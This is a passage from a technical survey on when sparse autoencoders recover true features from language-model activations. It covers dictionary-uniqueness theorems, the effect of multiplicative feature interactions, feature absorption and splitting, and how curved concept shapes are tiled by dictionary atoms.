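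Sparse codes, however, don't form a set of full dimension. If at most 50 of 16,000 features can be active, the possible codes consist of many 50-dimensional pieces in a 16,000-dimensional space. The proofs above differentiate with respect to every pair of features, so they need inputs around which all features can vary. Under this limit, when 50 features are active, the data contain no information about the effect of a small change in a 51st.

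One could apply the theorems separately to each group of activations that share a support. The strengths of the 50 active features can fill a 50-dimensional region, and the decoder can be invertible there. But one would first have to identify which activations share a support, and then match the features across supports. Each feature would still need to move the activation along a sufficiently curved path.

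### Theorems with weaker assumptions

Later theorems relax some of these conditions, but none discussed here covers sparse features that both interact and outnumber the dimensions. Matthes and colleagues allow decoders that are not invertible as a whole, but still require them to be locally invertible on an open set of feature values, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. Zhou and Klindt allow sparse features to outnumber the dimensions that matter for prediction, but their linearity result does not show how to separate the features.

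On/off features need a separate theory because their values don't fill a region. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) studies models with binary latent features. Its main results rely on each feature having two observed variables that depend on it alone. A supplementary result extends the identifiability argument beyond additive combinations to a model with every possible interaction between the features. Requiring coordinates that depend on a single feature would help in the earlier on/off example, because "coffee" and "star" each have one such coordinate, while the alternative feature $w$, which is on when exactly one of them is on, has none. But in superposition, few coordinates, if any, depend on a single feature.

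The order of interaction may be hard to establish. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) considers the easier case where the interacting inputs are observed. It defines the order by splitting a function into uncorrelated parts for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. When inputs are strongly correlated, the effect of a triple becomes hard to distinguish from the effects of pairs or single inputs. A model that must assign one order then does so arbitrarily, and the result changes from seed to seed. The paper leaves open when the data determine the order. The order is even harder to establish for latent features, as the saddle shows.

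## When sparsity makes a dictionary unique, and what interactions do to the proof

The theorems about decoders require inputs around which every feature can vary, and sparse codes don't provide them. Theorems about sparse dictionaries rely on sparsity instead. They assume that features combine only by addition, so that each activation is $x=Dz$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries in $z$, and they allow many more features than dimensions. When the activations also contain products of features, some steps of these proofs fail and others still hold.

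### When the dictionary is known

Suppose we know the dictionary $D$ and want to find the code. If two different $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then $D(z-z')=0$. The difference $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some set of at most $2k$ atoms is linearly dependent. Conversely, if some $2k$ atoms are linearly dependent, then a linear combination of them with coefficients that are not all zero equals zero. Moving $k$ of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different $k$-sparse codes for the same activation. Every $k$-sparse code is therefore unique exactly when every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent. This is the spark condition, which requires the spark of $D$, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, to exceed $2k$.

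At most $d$ vectors can be independent in $d$ dimensions, so the spark condition requires $d\ge2k$. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix with at least $2k$ rows satisfies the condition, although checking a given matrix is NP-hard. For $k=40$, 80 dimensions are therefore usually enough, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small has 768.

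With noise, independence is no longer sufficient. Two atoms 10° apart are linearly independent, but a small error in the activation can shift a lot of strength from one to the other. The usual remedy is the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for all sufficiently sparse $z$ and some $\delta<1$. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within $\epsilon$, then $\lVert D(z-z')\rVert\le2\epsilon$. Applying the property to $z-z'$, which is $2k$-sparse, gives

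$$\lVert z-z'\rVert\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

For the two atoms 10° apart, $1-\delta$ is only about 0.015, so the codes can differ by 16 times the reconstruction error.

### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the spark condition is still enough to make the dictionary unique if the data are rich enough. Any other dictionary with the same number of atoms that fits the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes must equal the true one, up to the order and scale of the atoms. An earlier theorem also required the other dictionary to satisfy the spark condition, but this one does not.

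The case $k=1$ needs only one activation per feature. Each activation is a multiple of a true atom and must also be a multiple of some atom in the other dictionary. Two true atoms can't match the same one, because they would then be parallel, so the atoms match one to one.

For larger $k$, the proof works with subspaces. Activations produced by "coffee" and "star" lie in a plane. The other dictionary has only finitely many supports, so if there are enough of these activations, two independent ones must share a support in that dictionary. The two atoms in that support then span the same plane. The same argument applies to "coffee" and "city", and the two planes intersect in the line along "coffee". Hillar and Sommer follow such intersections across all supports to match the atoms of the two dictionaries.

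Their theorem requires data from every possible support. If the strengths are random, $k+1$ activations per support are enough with probability one. But a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about $3\times10^{96}$ supports of size 40, so no dataset could include them all.

Garfinkle and Hillar need far fewer supports. They require the singleton intersection property, which means that the supports containing a given atom have only that atom in common. For example, 4,096 atoms can be arranged in a 64 by 64 grid, with each row and each column as a support. Each atom is the only one shared by its row and column, so 128 supports of size 64 are enough. They also replace the full spark condition with a weaker one, that the atoms in the union of any two supports that occur are linearly independent.

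Their theorem also covers noisy activations, and the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to the noise. It still applies when the learned dictionary is somewhat too large. In the grid example, if the learned dictionary has 100 atoms too many, it still contains at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true atoms. But the sample size needed for the guarantee is astronomical, because the proof requires more than $(k-1)\binom{K}{k}$ activations for each support, where $K$ is the number of atoms. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary.

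Both theorems also require the strengths to vary enough that any $k$ of the activations used for a support are linearly independent. On/off features fail this condition for $k>1$, and composed atoms can fit them exactly.

### Agreement between two autoencoders

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues adapt these ideas to SAEs. They first prove that, for some dictionaries, the codes remain ambiguous even if every training run returns exactly the same atoms (Theorem 3.2).

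The construction places two perpendicular atoms and two tilted ones in the same plane. The perpendicular pair is $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0,1)$, and the tilted pair is $d_3\propto(2,1)$ and $d_4\propto(1,2)$, scaled to length 1. Up to rounding, the activation $(1.34,\,1.34)$ equals both $1.34\,d_1+1.34\,d_2$ and $d_3+d_4$. One encoder can always use the first pair and another the second, with the same reconstruction error. The theorem only shows that such dictionaries exist. In the general construction, all atoms lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, so the dictionary is much more redundant than one trained on real activations would normally be.

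The positive result, Theorem 3.6, gives conditions under which two SAEs nearly agree on both atoms and codes:

- For any two supports that occur, the atoms in their union satisfy the restricted isometry property with the same $\delta<1$. Nelson and colleagues call this the approximate restricted isometry property.
- For every atom, two of the supports that occur share only that atom. For every pair of atoms, two disjoint supports occur that contain one atom each.
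- Within each support, the codes are spread out over a set of positive volume.
- The reconstruction error is small for almost every activation.
- The activations are bounded, and each code is the best least-squares fit for its support.

The proof first matches each support in one SAE to a support in the other whose atoms span nearly the same subspace. It then finds individual atoms by intersecting these subspaces. If everything else stays fixed, the remaining differences in the atoms and codes go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

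Nelson and colleagues checked a non-probabilistic version of the theorems in Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original condition on the codes was too weak. It guaranteed varied codes for each support in the first SAE, but the proof needs varied codes that also share a support in the second SAE. The positive-volume condition fixes this.

The theorem is about agreement between two SAEs, but it can also show that one SAE is close to the true dictionary. If a true additive dictionary has the same number of atoms and the same sparsity as the SAEs and satisfies the theorem's conditions, it can replace one SAE in the theorem, and the other SAE must then be close to it.

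The condition on the error is very strict. It reads

$$\epsilon\le\frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha+2)},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. For activations of length 1, $\zeta$ can't be much larger than $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. With $k=40$, the error therefore has to be below about 0.7% of the activation's length, even in the best case. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a small language model with $k=40$ had typical errors of about 40%. Since the constants are worst-case bounds, this doesn't show that trained dictionaries are unstable, but the theorem can't guarantee that they are stable either.

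### Extremely sparse features

The theorems so far assume an encoder that finds good codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead analyzes an SAE with a simple encoder and tied weights, meaning the decoder matrix is the transpose of the encoder matrix. It assumes that features are independent and nonnegative, and that each is zero with probability $S$.

In one of their examples, two features have opposite directions and strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, so the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. In another, three directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other, and the SAE returns $(0.3,\,0,\,0)$ for strengths of $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. Part of the loss in these examples is unavoidable. Three equal strengths cancel at these angles, so $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$ gives the same activation as $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. But $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$ fits the activation exactly, while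 the SAE's simple encoder misses the second feature.

Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions become optimal as $S$ approaches 1, and that they are the only optimum if the dictionary has as many atoms as features. In this limit, almost every input with an active feature has only one, so features don't cancel each other. Language model activations appear to be much less sparse. If an average of 50 out of 16,000 features are active, each feature is off 99.7% of the time, but nearly every input still has dozens of active features.

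The theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ nonzero vectors can satisfy this, so the theorem covers at most 1,536 features in a 768-dimensional activation. The five directions of the pentagon in the earlier superposition example violate the assumption, since at most four directions in a plane can satisfy it. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to activation coordinates that mix more features.

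Tied weights matter for this result. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights can reach almost zero loss without recovering any true feature, even when features are extremely sparse. For example, let "coffee" be $(1,0)$ and "star" be $(0,1)$, and let the encoder give the code $(2,1)$ for "coffee" alone and $(1,2)$ for "star" alone. With atoms $(2/3,-1/3)$ and $(-1/3,2/3)$, the decoder reconstructs both features perfectly, even though each atom is active for both.

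This solution uses two active atoms for an input with one active feature. The argument for $k=1$ would rule it out if the code had to be as sparse as the features. The results of Tang and colleagues therefore don't contradict the uniqueness theorems, but do show that low loss from a sparse-looking architecture doesn't guarantee that the features have been recovered.

Even when the best solution is unique, training may not find it. Tang and colleagues describe a two-atom SAE that allows one active atom per input. One atom responds to both of two perpendicular features, and the other never activates. Gradient descent stays at this solution even though a perfect one exists. They propose fixing some learned features to known directions, which helped in their experiments but requires knowing those directions in advance.

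### Where these results assume additivity

Zhou and Klindt connect sparse coding to their earlier result about training on predictions. Suppose the features $z$ are $k$-sparse, the correct predictions depend on them only through $A^*z$, and $A^*$ satisfies the spark condition. If the activation has enough dimensions, its prediction-relevant part is $Az$, and $A$ has the same null space as $A^*$. So $A$ also satisfies the spark condition, and the activation determines the features once $A$ is known. The argument requires logits that are linear in the features. If products of features count as additional features, the enlarged matrix must satisfy the spark condition.

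Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *From superposition to sparse codes* and offer some evidence for it. They compared a vision model's representation of an image containing an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its representations of separate images of each. Across 10 such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the representation of the combined image than the two separate representations were to each other. The same comparison on raw pixels showed no significant effect.

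This test can't rule out interactions of moderate size. Suppose two features contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1, and their interaction adds a vector of length 0.5 perpendicular to both. The cosine similarity between the sum of the two feature vectors and the full activation is still 0.94.

### Treating each product as an atom

None of these papers covers products, so the calculations below, which use the pair model without an offset, are the report's own. The simplest way to apply the additive theorems is to give each interaction vector $b_{ij}$ its own atom, like the correction atom in the saddle example. But $k$ active features then produce $k+k(k-1)/2$ active terms, and the spark condition requires twice that many dimensions.

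| Active features | Active terms, if all pairs interact | Dimensions needed if features only add | Dimensions needed if each product is an atom |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 | 378 | 54 | 756 |
| 40 | 820 | 80 | 1,640 |
| 64 | 2,080 | 128 | 4,160 |

With 768 dimensions, the condition can hold for at most 27 active features if all pairs interact, and for more if many pairs don't. With 40 active features, for example, it can hold only if at most 344 of the 780 pairs have an interaction vector.

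Noise makes the requirement stricter. Hillar and Sommer cite a standard result that accurate recovery is possible if $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(K/k)$. With 40 active features out of 4,096, $k\log(K/k)$ is about 185. If products also count as atoms, 820 terms are active out of about 8.4 million, and the value rises to about 7,600.

### What survives without rich supports

Even with enough dimensions, product atoms break the condition on supports. Any two supports containing the atom for "coffee" times "star" must also contain the atoms for "coffee" and "star", so they share at least three atoms. The singleton intersection property therefore fails, and so does the richness condition of Nelson and colleagues. The atom for "star" has the same problem in the earlier example where it occurs only with "coffee".

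The rest of the subspace argument can still work if the features themselves have rich supports, both dictionaries satisfy the independence condition for every union of two supports that occurs, and strengths vary continuously. Two supports that share only the feature "coffee" share no product atom, so their subspaces still meet in the line along $d_1$. The individual feature directions are therefore still identifiable.

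Two supports whose only common features are "coffee" and "star" meet in the three-dimensional space spanned by $d_1$, $d_2$ and $b_{12}$. The direction of the third atom within this space remains undetermined. It can be $b_{12}$ plus any multiples of $d_1$ and $d_2$, because changes in the other two strengths can compensate. For example, with $c=b_{12}+d_1$,

$$z_1d_1+z_2d_2+z_1z_2b_{12}=z_1(1-z_2)\,d_1+z_2d_2+z_1z_2\,c.$$

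For strengths $(2,1)$, the code is $(2,1,2)$ with the original atoms and $(0,1,2)$ with the new ones, so "coffee" seems to be off in the new code although its strength is 2. If "star" never has a strength above 1, all coefficients on the right are nonnegative, so an SAE that requires nonnegative codes can use this description too.

Products also violate the repaired condition of Nelson and colleagues, which requires codes to fill a set of positive volume. The codes $(z_1,z_2,z_1z_2)$ lie on a surface, which has no volume in three dimensions. Nelson and colleagues regard codes with fewer degrees of freedom than active atoms as pathological, but such codes are normal with products, since 40 strengths determine all 820 terms. The older theorems require only linearly independent codes, which products allow, as in $(1,1,1)$, $(2,1,2)$ and $(1,2,2)$.

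### Products that depend on their features

Treating products as free atoms ignores that $z_1$ and $z_2$ determine $z_1z_2$. If the decoder is known, using this fact greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed for unique recovery. Two different codes with $k$ active features each together have at most $2k$ unknown strengths, which must satisfy $d$ equations for both codes to give the same activation. If $d$ exceeds $2k$, there are more equations than unknowns, so we expect no solution.

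If two codes differ, some feature $i$ has different strengths in them. The difference between their activations then contains a nonzero multiple of $d_i$, so changing $d_i$ can move that difference in any direction. The transversality theorem, a standard result in geometry, then implies that for almost every choice of the vectors $d_i$, no two different codes give the same activation, whatever the interaction vectors are. So 81 dimensions are enough for 40 active features, instead of 1,640. In the additive case, 80 are enough because two codes that give the same activation still do so after we multiply both by the same number, which removes one unknown.

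With fewer dimensions, interactions can cause ambiguities that an additive decoder with the same directions wouldn't have. Suppose that two features weaken each other:

$$x=z_1(1-z_2)\,d_1+z_2(1-z_1)\,d_2.$$

In a plane, the strengths $(0.2,\,0.3)$ and $(0.7,\,0.8)$ both give $0.14\,d_1+0.24\,d_2$. Without the interaction, each activation would have only one code.

The count of $2k+1$ concerns only exact uniqueness. Different codes can still give activations so similar that noise makes them indistinguishable, and finding the code may be difficult. The larger assumption is that the decoder is known, because it includes the interaction vectors, and a dictionary with thousands of features has millions of possible ones.

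The dependence also helps determine the interaction vector when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are known. In the example with $c$, the third coefficient is $z_1z_2$, while the product of the other two is $z_1z_2(1-z_2)$. These aren't proportional when the strengths vary, so a method that requires the third coefficient to be a constant times the product of the other two would rule out $c$. With on/off features, the third coefficient is nonzero only when both strengths are 1, so there is nothing to compare across inputs, which makes the requirement much weaker.

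### Inputs with one active feature

When "coffee" is the only active feature, every product is zero and the activation is $z_1d_1$. These activations lie on a line through the origin, regardless of how "coffee" interacts with other features. If the data include enough such inputs for each feature, we can recover the feature directions from the lines, as in the additive case with $k=1$. We can then recover $b_{12}$ from inputs where only "coffee" and "star" are active.

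Puigt, Griffin and Mouchtaris (2012), in *Post-Nonlinear Sparse Component Analysis Using Single-Source Zones and Functional Data Clustering*, use this idea to separate recordings of several speakers. Their method looks for short stretches of time in which only one person speaks. In their main model, each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices and then distorts it:

$$x_i=f_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}s_j\Big).$$

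When only one person is speaking, the signals from any two microphones lie on a curve when plotted against each other. The method groups these curves by speaker, uses them to estimate the distortions $f_i$, and reverses the distortions. A linear method can then separate the voices, even if there are more speakers than microphones.

This model contains products. For instance, with $f(u)=u+u^2$, two voices of equal weight produce the term $2s_1s_2$, along with $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$. The same distortion applies to all pairs of voices. In the pair model, however, each pair has its own vector $b_{ij}$ and there are no squared terms, so undoing one distortion per coordinate would not remove the interactions. Puigt and colleagues extend their method to more general mixtures, but the extended method still relies on finding stretches with a single source.

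Speech has pauses, but few language model inputs probably activate only one feature. If features were independent and an average of 40 were active, the probability that exactly one was active would be about $2\times10^{-16}$. Comparing two inputs that differ only in the strength of "coffee" is only a partial substitute, because the difference between their activations also depends on the other active features that "coffee" interacts with.

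### Theorems about sparse nonlinear models

Several other theorems combine sparsity with nonlinear decoders, but "sparse" often describes the decoder rather than the code. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), each coordinate of the data depends on only a few features, but all features may be active at once. Each feature must have two "anchor" coordinates that depend on it alone and in the same way. The features can then be recovered up to order and a one-to-one function of each, even if they are correlated.

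This theorem allows products. In one of their simulations, two correlated features produce seven coordinates:

$$(z_1,\;2z_1,\;3z_1^2,\;4z_2,\;5z_2,\;6\sin z_2,\;7z_1z_2).$$

Their method started with five features, discarded three and recovered the two true ones. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* relaxes the requirement on a feature's anchors so that their average values only have to be proportional to each other, but it adds the condition that these values always rise or always fall as the feature increases. Anchors can then be found from the correlations between coordinates, because two anchors for the same feature correlate with all other coordinates in the same proportions.

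However, every feature needs two anchors of its own, so there can be at most half as many features as coordinates. A 768-dimensional activation could have at most 384 features, so superposition is impossible under this assumption. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends Zheng and colleagues' theorem about sparse Jacobians, but again to data with more coordinates than features.

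Some theorems allow more features than dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies when the directions of independent features can be recovered in this case, but only for linear decoders. Recovering the strengths as well would still require sparsity or another assumption. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) allows a nonlinear model to have more features than observed variables. It relies on a second observed variable, like the side information in nonlinear ICA, and its theorem for this case doesn't guarantee recovery of individual features rather than linear mixtures of them.

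Another problem arises when the decoder is linear for each support but changes between supports. Suppose that "coffee" has direction $d_1$ when it is alone, $d_1+b_{12}$ when "star" is also on, and $d_1+b_{13}$ when "city" is also on. Each pair of active features still spans a plane, so no extra dimensions are needed to distinguish the supports. But the plane for "coffee" and "star" and the plane for "coffee" and "city" usually meet only at the origin, so their intersection no longer gives a direction for "coffee".

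None of these theorems covers features that are sparse, outnumber the dimensions and interact through general products. The model of Puigt and colleagues comes closest, because it allows sparse sources to outnumber the observations and includes some products. But it has a single distortion per coordinate instead of the pair model's separate interaction vectors, and it needs inputs with only one active source.

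## What an additive dictionary does with interacting features

Even without a uniqueness theorem for interacting features, one can work out what SAE training favors by asking which dictionaries minimize the loss. This requires no assumptions about how the activations arose. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, does this for the L1 penalty. With unit-length atoms $a_i$ and nonnegative codes $\hat z_i$, the loss is

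$$\mathbb E\Big[\big\lVert x-b-\sum_i\hat z_ia_i\big\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i\hat z_i\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dorrell lets the codes take whatever values minimize this loss, while a real SAE has to compute them with an encoder.

### When one atom takes over part of another

Take two atoms $a_1$ and $a_2$ at an angle $\theta$. One can tilt $a_2$ slightly toward $a_1$ and reduce the first code to compensate:

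$$\hat z_1a_1+\hat z_2a_2=(\hat z_1-\epsilon\hat z_2)\,a_1+\hat z_2\,(a_2+\epsilon a_1).$$

The reconstruction stays the same. For small $\epsilon$, the tilted atom has length $1+\epsilon\cos\theta$, so rescaling it to length 1 increases the second code by $\epsilon\hat z_2\cos\theta$. The sum of the codes therefore falls by $\epsilon\hat z_2(1-\cos\theta)$.

The difficulty is with inputs where only the second atom is active, because the first code would become negative there. To prevent this, one can add $\epsilon m$ to the first code on every input, where $m$ is the largest value of $\hat z_2$ while atom 1 is off, and adjust the offset $b$ to cancel the addition. The tilt then lowers the loss if the average saving exceeds $\epsilon m$. At an optimum it can't, so

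$$(1-\cos\theta)\,\mathbb E[\hat z_2]\;\le\;\max_{\hat z_1=0}\hat z_2.$$

Similarly, tilting $a_2$ away from $a_1$ shows that the left side must be at least the smallest value of $\hat z_2$ while atom 1 is off. This condition holds automatically if both atoms are sometimes off together.

Dorrell's full condition considers all other atoms at once. Divide each code by its average, and collect the normalized codes from all inputs where atom 1 is off. Some weighted average of these must equal the list of values $1-\cos\theta_{1j}$, with one value for each atom $j$. In geometric terms, the list must lie in the convex hull of the normalized codes:

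$$\big(1-\cos\theta_{1j}\big)_j\in\operatorname{conv}\Big\{\big(\hat z_j/\mathbb E[\hat z_j]\big)_j:\hat z_1=0\Big\}.$$

Independent sparse features easily satisfy the pairwise condition. If "star" has strength 1 in 5% of inputs and its atom is perpendicular to the atom for "coffee", the condition requires only that $0.05\le1$. In Dorrell's simulations with two atoms, training mixed the features only when the condition predicted it.

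### Dogs and labradors

All labradors are dogs, so a "labrador" feature is off whenever "dog" is off. The right side of the pairwise condition is then zero, which requires $\cos\theta=1$, so the two atoms would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain two distinct atoms where one is active only when the other is.

Suppose "dog" has strength 1 in 2% of inputs, "labrador" has strength 1 in a quarter of those, and their directions are perpendicular. With an atom for each, the codes sum to 0.025 on average. If the "labrador" atom instead points along the sum of both directions, the codes for a labrador input sum to $\sqrt2$ instead of 2, and the average falls to about 0.022. The "dog" atom is then active only for dogs that aren't labradors.

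This is called absorption, and researchers first noticed it in atoms for spelling, such as one for words starting with S that stays off for "short". In a related effect, feature splitting, the general atom disappears altogether. In Dorrell's example, a larger dictionary replaced an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, with separate atoms for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category, here "dogs of no listed breed". Both effects make the atoms mutually exclusive, and mutually exclusive atoms at right angles always satisfy the condition if they are sometimes all off at once.

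The activations in this example contain a "dog" feature by construction, but L1 training still removes its atom. So if a real dictionary has no atom for a general feature, that is not evidence that the network lacks the feature.

### Why the correction atom is unstable

In the saddle example, $x=(z_1,z_2,z_1z_2)$, the correction atom is active only when "coffee" and "star" are both active, just as "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. It is also perpendicular to the "coffee" and "star" atoms. L1 training therefore can't settle on the true features plus a correction.

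Tilting the correction atom toward both features lowers the sum of the codes when both are active. For on/off features, the tilt can continue until the atom points along $(1,1,1)$. This is the composed atom, which also gave the fewest active terms in the earlier comparison. The table compares the sums.

| Dictionary | Both strengths 1 | Strengths independent and uniform from 0 to 1 (average) |
|---|---:|---:|
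| Three axis atoms | 3 | 1.25 |
| "Coffee", "star" and a composed atom | 1.73 | 0.93 |
| A separate atom for every direction | 1.73 | 0.82 |

With on/off features, the three atoms of the second dictionary mean "only coffee", "only star" and "both". They are mutually exclusive and satisfy Dorrell's condition. The "only coffee" atom is off at "Starbucks", even though $z_1 = 1$ there.

If the features only added, the composed atom would still have a lower sparsity penalty, 1.41 instead of 2. Demian Till made an early version of this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an atom for "red triangle" that replaces "red" and "triangle". The interaction increases the difference from 0.59 to 1.27. It also removes the alternative of separate atoms for independent features, which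 can be stable without the product because "star" reaches its full strength while "coffee" is off.

If a dictionary has no room for a third atom, the product ends up partly in the reconstruction error and partly in the other two atoms. If the codes equal the true strengths and each feature is independently on in 5% of inputs, least squares gives atoms along $d_1+0.05\,b_{12}$ and $d_2+0.05\,b_{12}$. If half of each feature's occurrences coincide with the other's, the factor rises to 0.34, and the "coffee" atom leans 19° toward $b_{12}$. Dorrell derives a second condition for such cases. If a pattern in the error occurs only while some atom is active, that atom has to lean toward the pattern, even if their directions were originally perpendicular.

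### When general atoms survive

These results depend on the L1 penalty. TopK has no such penalty, and Peng and colleagues show that it can tolerate nested features. If a child atom $a_c$ is active only when its parent $a_p$ is, then for any $t\ge0$

$$\hat z_pa_p+\hat z_ca_c=(\hat z_p+t\hat z_c)\,a_p+\hat z_c\,(a_c-ta_p).$$

Up to the scale of the atoms, all these descriptions use the same atoms on the same inputs, so TopK doesn't select one over another. The labels would be the same even though the directions aren't unique.

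Splitting can still occur under TopK if atoms are scarce. Peng and colleagues consider three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one atom, the best choice is mostly "pet". With two atoms, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom responds to all pets. With three, each feature can have its own atom. But the two-atom solution needs only one active atom per animal, so a tight limit on active atoms can favor it even in a large dictionary.

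They looked for this pattern in TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms, trained on text embeddings from two models. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, one atom responded to at least 88% of the words with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the closest match still responded to every "ah" word but to only 24% to 39% of the words with each of the other prefixes, which had their own atoms. With 131,072 atoms, a general "a" atom again responded to at least 93% of each group, alongside separate atoms for the four prefixes. This dip in the general atom's coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active atoms as the largest, so the limit on active atoms was probably the main cause of splitting here.

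The largest Gemini dictionary also contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, identified from correlated activity. L1 training would make strictly nested pairs unstable, so Dorrell's rule doesn't apply to every kind of SAE. The TopK results come from embeddings of whole texts, though, and may not hold for activations inside a language model.

Allowing more active atoms is a less practical remedy for products. An animal needs one extra atom for its breed, but 40 active features that all interact with each other need 780 correction atoms as well. Peng and colleagues allowed at most 128 active atoms. Training can also get stuck, even without an L1 penalty. Tang and colleagues prove that hierarchical features create absorbed solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder.

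### Wider dictionaries and rays

With an L1 penalty, adding atoms does not restore the general ones. When an input uses several atoms, their codes sum to at least the distance from $b$ to the reconstruction, by the triangle inequality. A single atom pointing from $b$ to the reconstruction needs a code of exactly that distance, so its penalty is lower unless the original atoms all point the same way. With an unlimited number of atoms, the best dictionary therefore has one atom for every ray from $b$ that contains data. Dorrell shows that activations within $\lambda$ of $b$ need no atom, and that adding an atom can lower the loss as long as some reconstruction error is longer than $\lambda$.

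The offset $b$ also decides where zero lies. When $\lambda$ is very small, the best $b$ in an unlimited dictionary is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. For a single quantity such as sentiment, this is the ordinary median, and the data lie on two rays from it, so the dictionary has two opposite atoms, one for positive and one for negative sentiment. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, as with a sparse feature, one atom is enough. Dorrell uses this to explain the pairs of opposite, frequently active atoms that other researchers found in the language model Gemma 2. The zero point of such a pair comes from the training loss, so it need not play any role in the network's computation.

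A dictionary needs at most one atom per combination of on/off features, whether the features add or multiply, but with continuous strengths, interactions increase the number of atoms needed. If "coffee" and "star" only add, doubling both strengths leaves the activation's direction unchanged, and the possible directions form a quarter circle. Nine atoms are enough to have one within 5° of every activation. If the product of the strengths adds a third coordinate, doubling both strengths quadruples that coordinate and changes the direction. Every direction with three positive coordinates then corresponds to exactly one pair of strengths. These directions cover an eighth of a sphere, so having an atom within 5° of each one requires at least 66 atoms.

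### Covering a curved sheet

The activations of the interacting pair form a curved sheet in three dimensions. Three atoms can represent the whole sheet if all three are allowed to be active at once, or many atoms can each cover a small patch. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study this choice for curved shapes (manifolds) in general. They call it capture when one small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs the whole shape, and tiling when different atoms cover different parts. Tiling can take the form of shattering, where distant parts of the shape share almost no active atoms, or dilution, where the sets of active atoms overlap but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

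To test this, Bhalla and colleagues generated activations as sparse sums of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on these activations. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four atoms could be active at once. With fewer, the shapes broke into fragments, and with more, redundant atoms diluted them. So the same shapes can produce very different dictionaries, depending on how many active atoms the researcher allows.

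They then examined layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as temperature, color, the day of the week and the year. Five types of SAE gave similar results. For each concept, the best few atoms explained only part of the variation, and adding atoms kept improving the fit well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Some atoms for years responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Different atoms responded to different days of the week. This is mostly dilution, and looking at one atom at a time would not reveal the underlying circle or curve.

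Bhalla and colleagues also found the curvature in the raw activations, so it does not come from the SAE. When they moved activations step by step along these shapes, for example from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the probabilities of related next tokens changed smoothly. The network's output therefore depends on position along the shape.

But a curved shape does not prove that features multiply. A single feature can follow a curve without interacting with other features. Peng and colleagues add that correlations between feature strengths can produce such shapes on their own, even if the features have fixed directions and combine additively. The three-atom description of the saddle is an example.

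Tiling atoms that belong together may point in quite different directions, so comparing directions is a poor way to group them. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit a statistical model of which atoms are active together, after accounting for how often each is active. Capture produces positive links between atoms of the same shape, and shattering produces negative ones. On Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without labels. But atoms with mixed roles blur the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround.

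### Dorrell's condition in GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on a 24,576-atom, L1-trained SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5% of 65,024 tokens from the training distribution. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. When the cutoff was lowered to 0.2%, none of the resulting 77 million pairs violated it either.

This result is weaker than it appears, because a single token at which the child is active without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass. In the earlier example, one labrador that the "dog" feature misses would satisfy the pairwise condition, although the absorbing dictionary would still have a lower total loss over a million inputs at any ordinary value of $\lambda$. The condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and most pairs of unrelated atoms would pass it in any dictionary.

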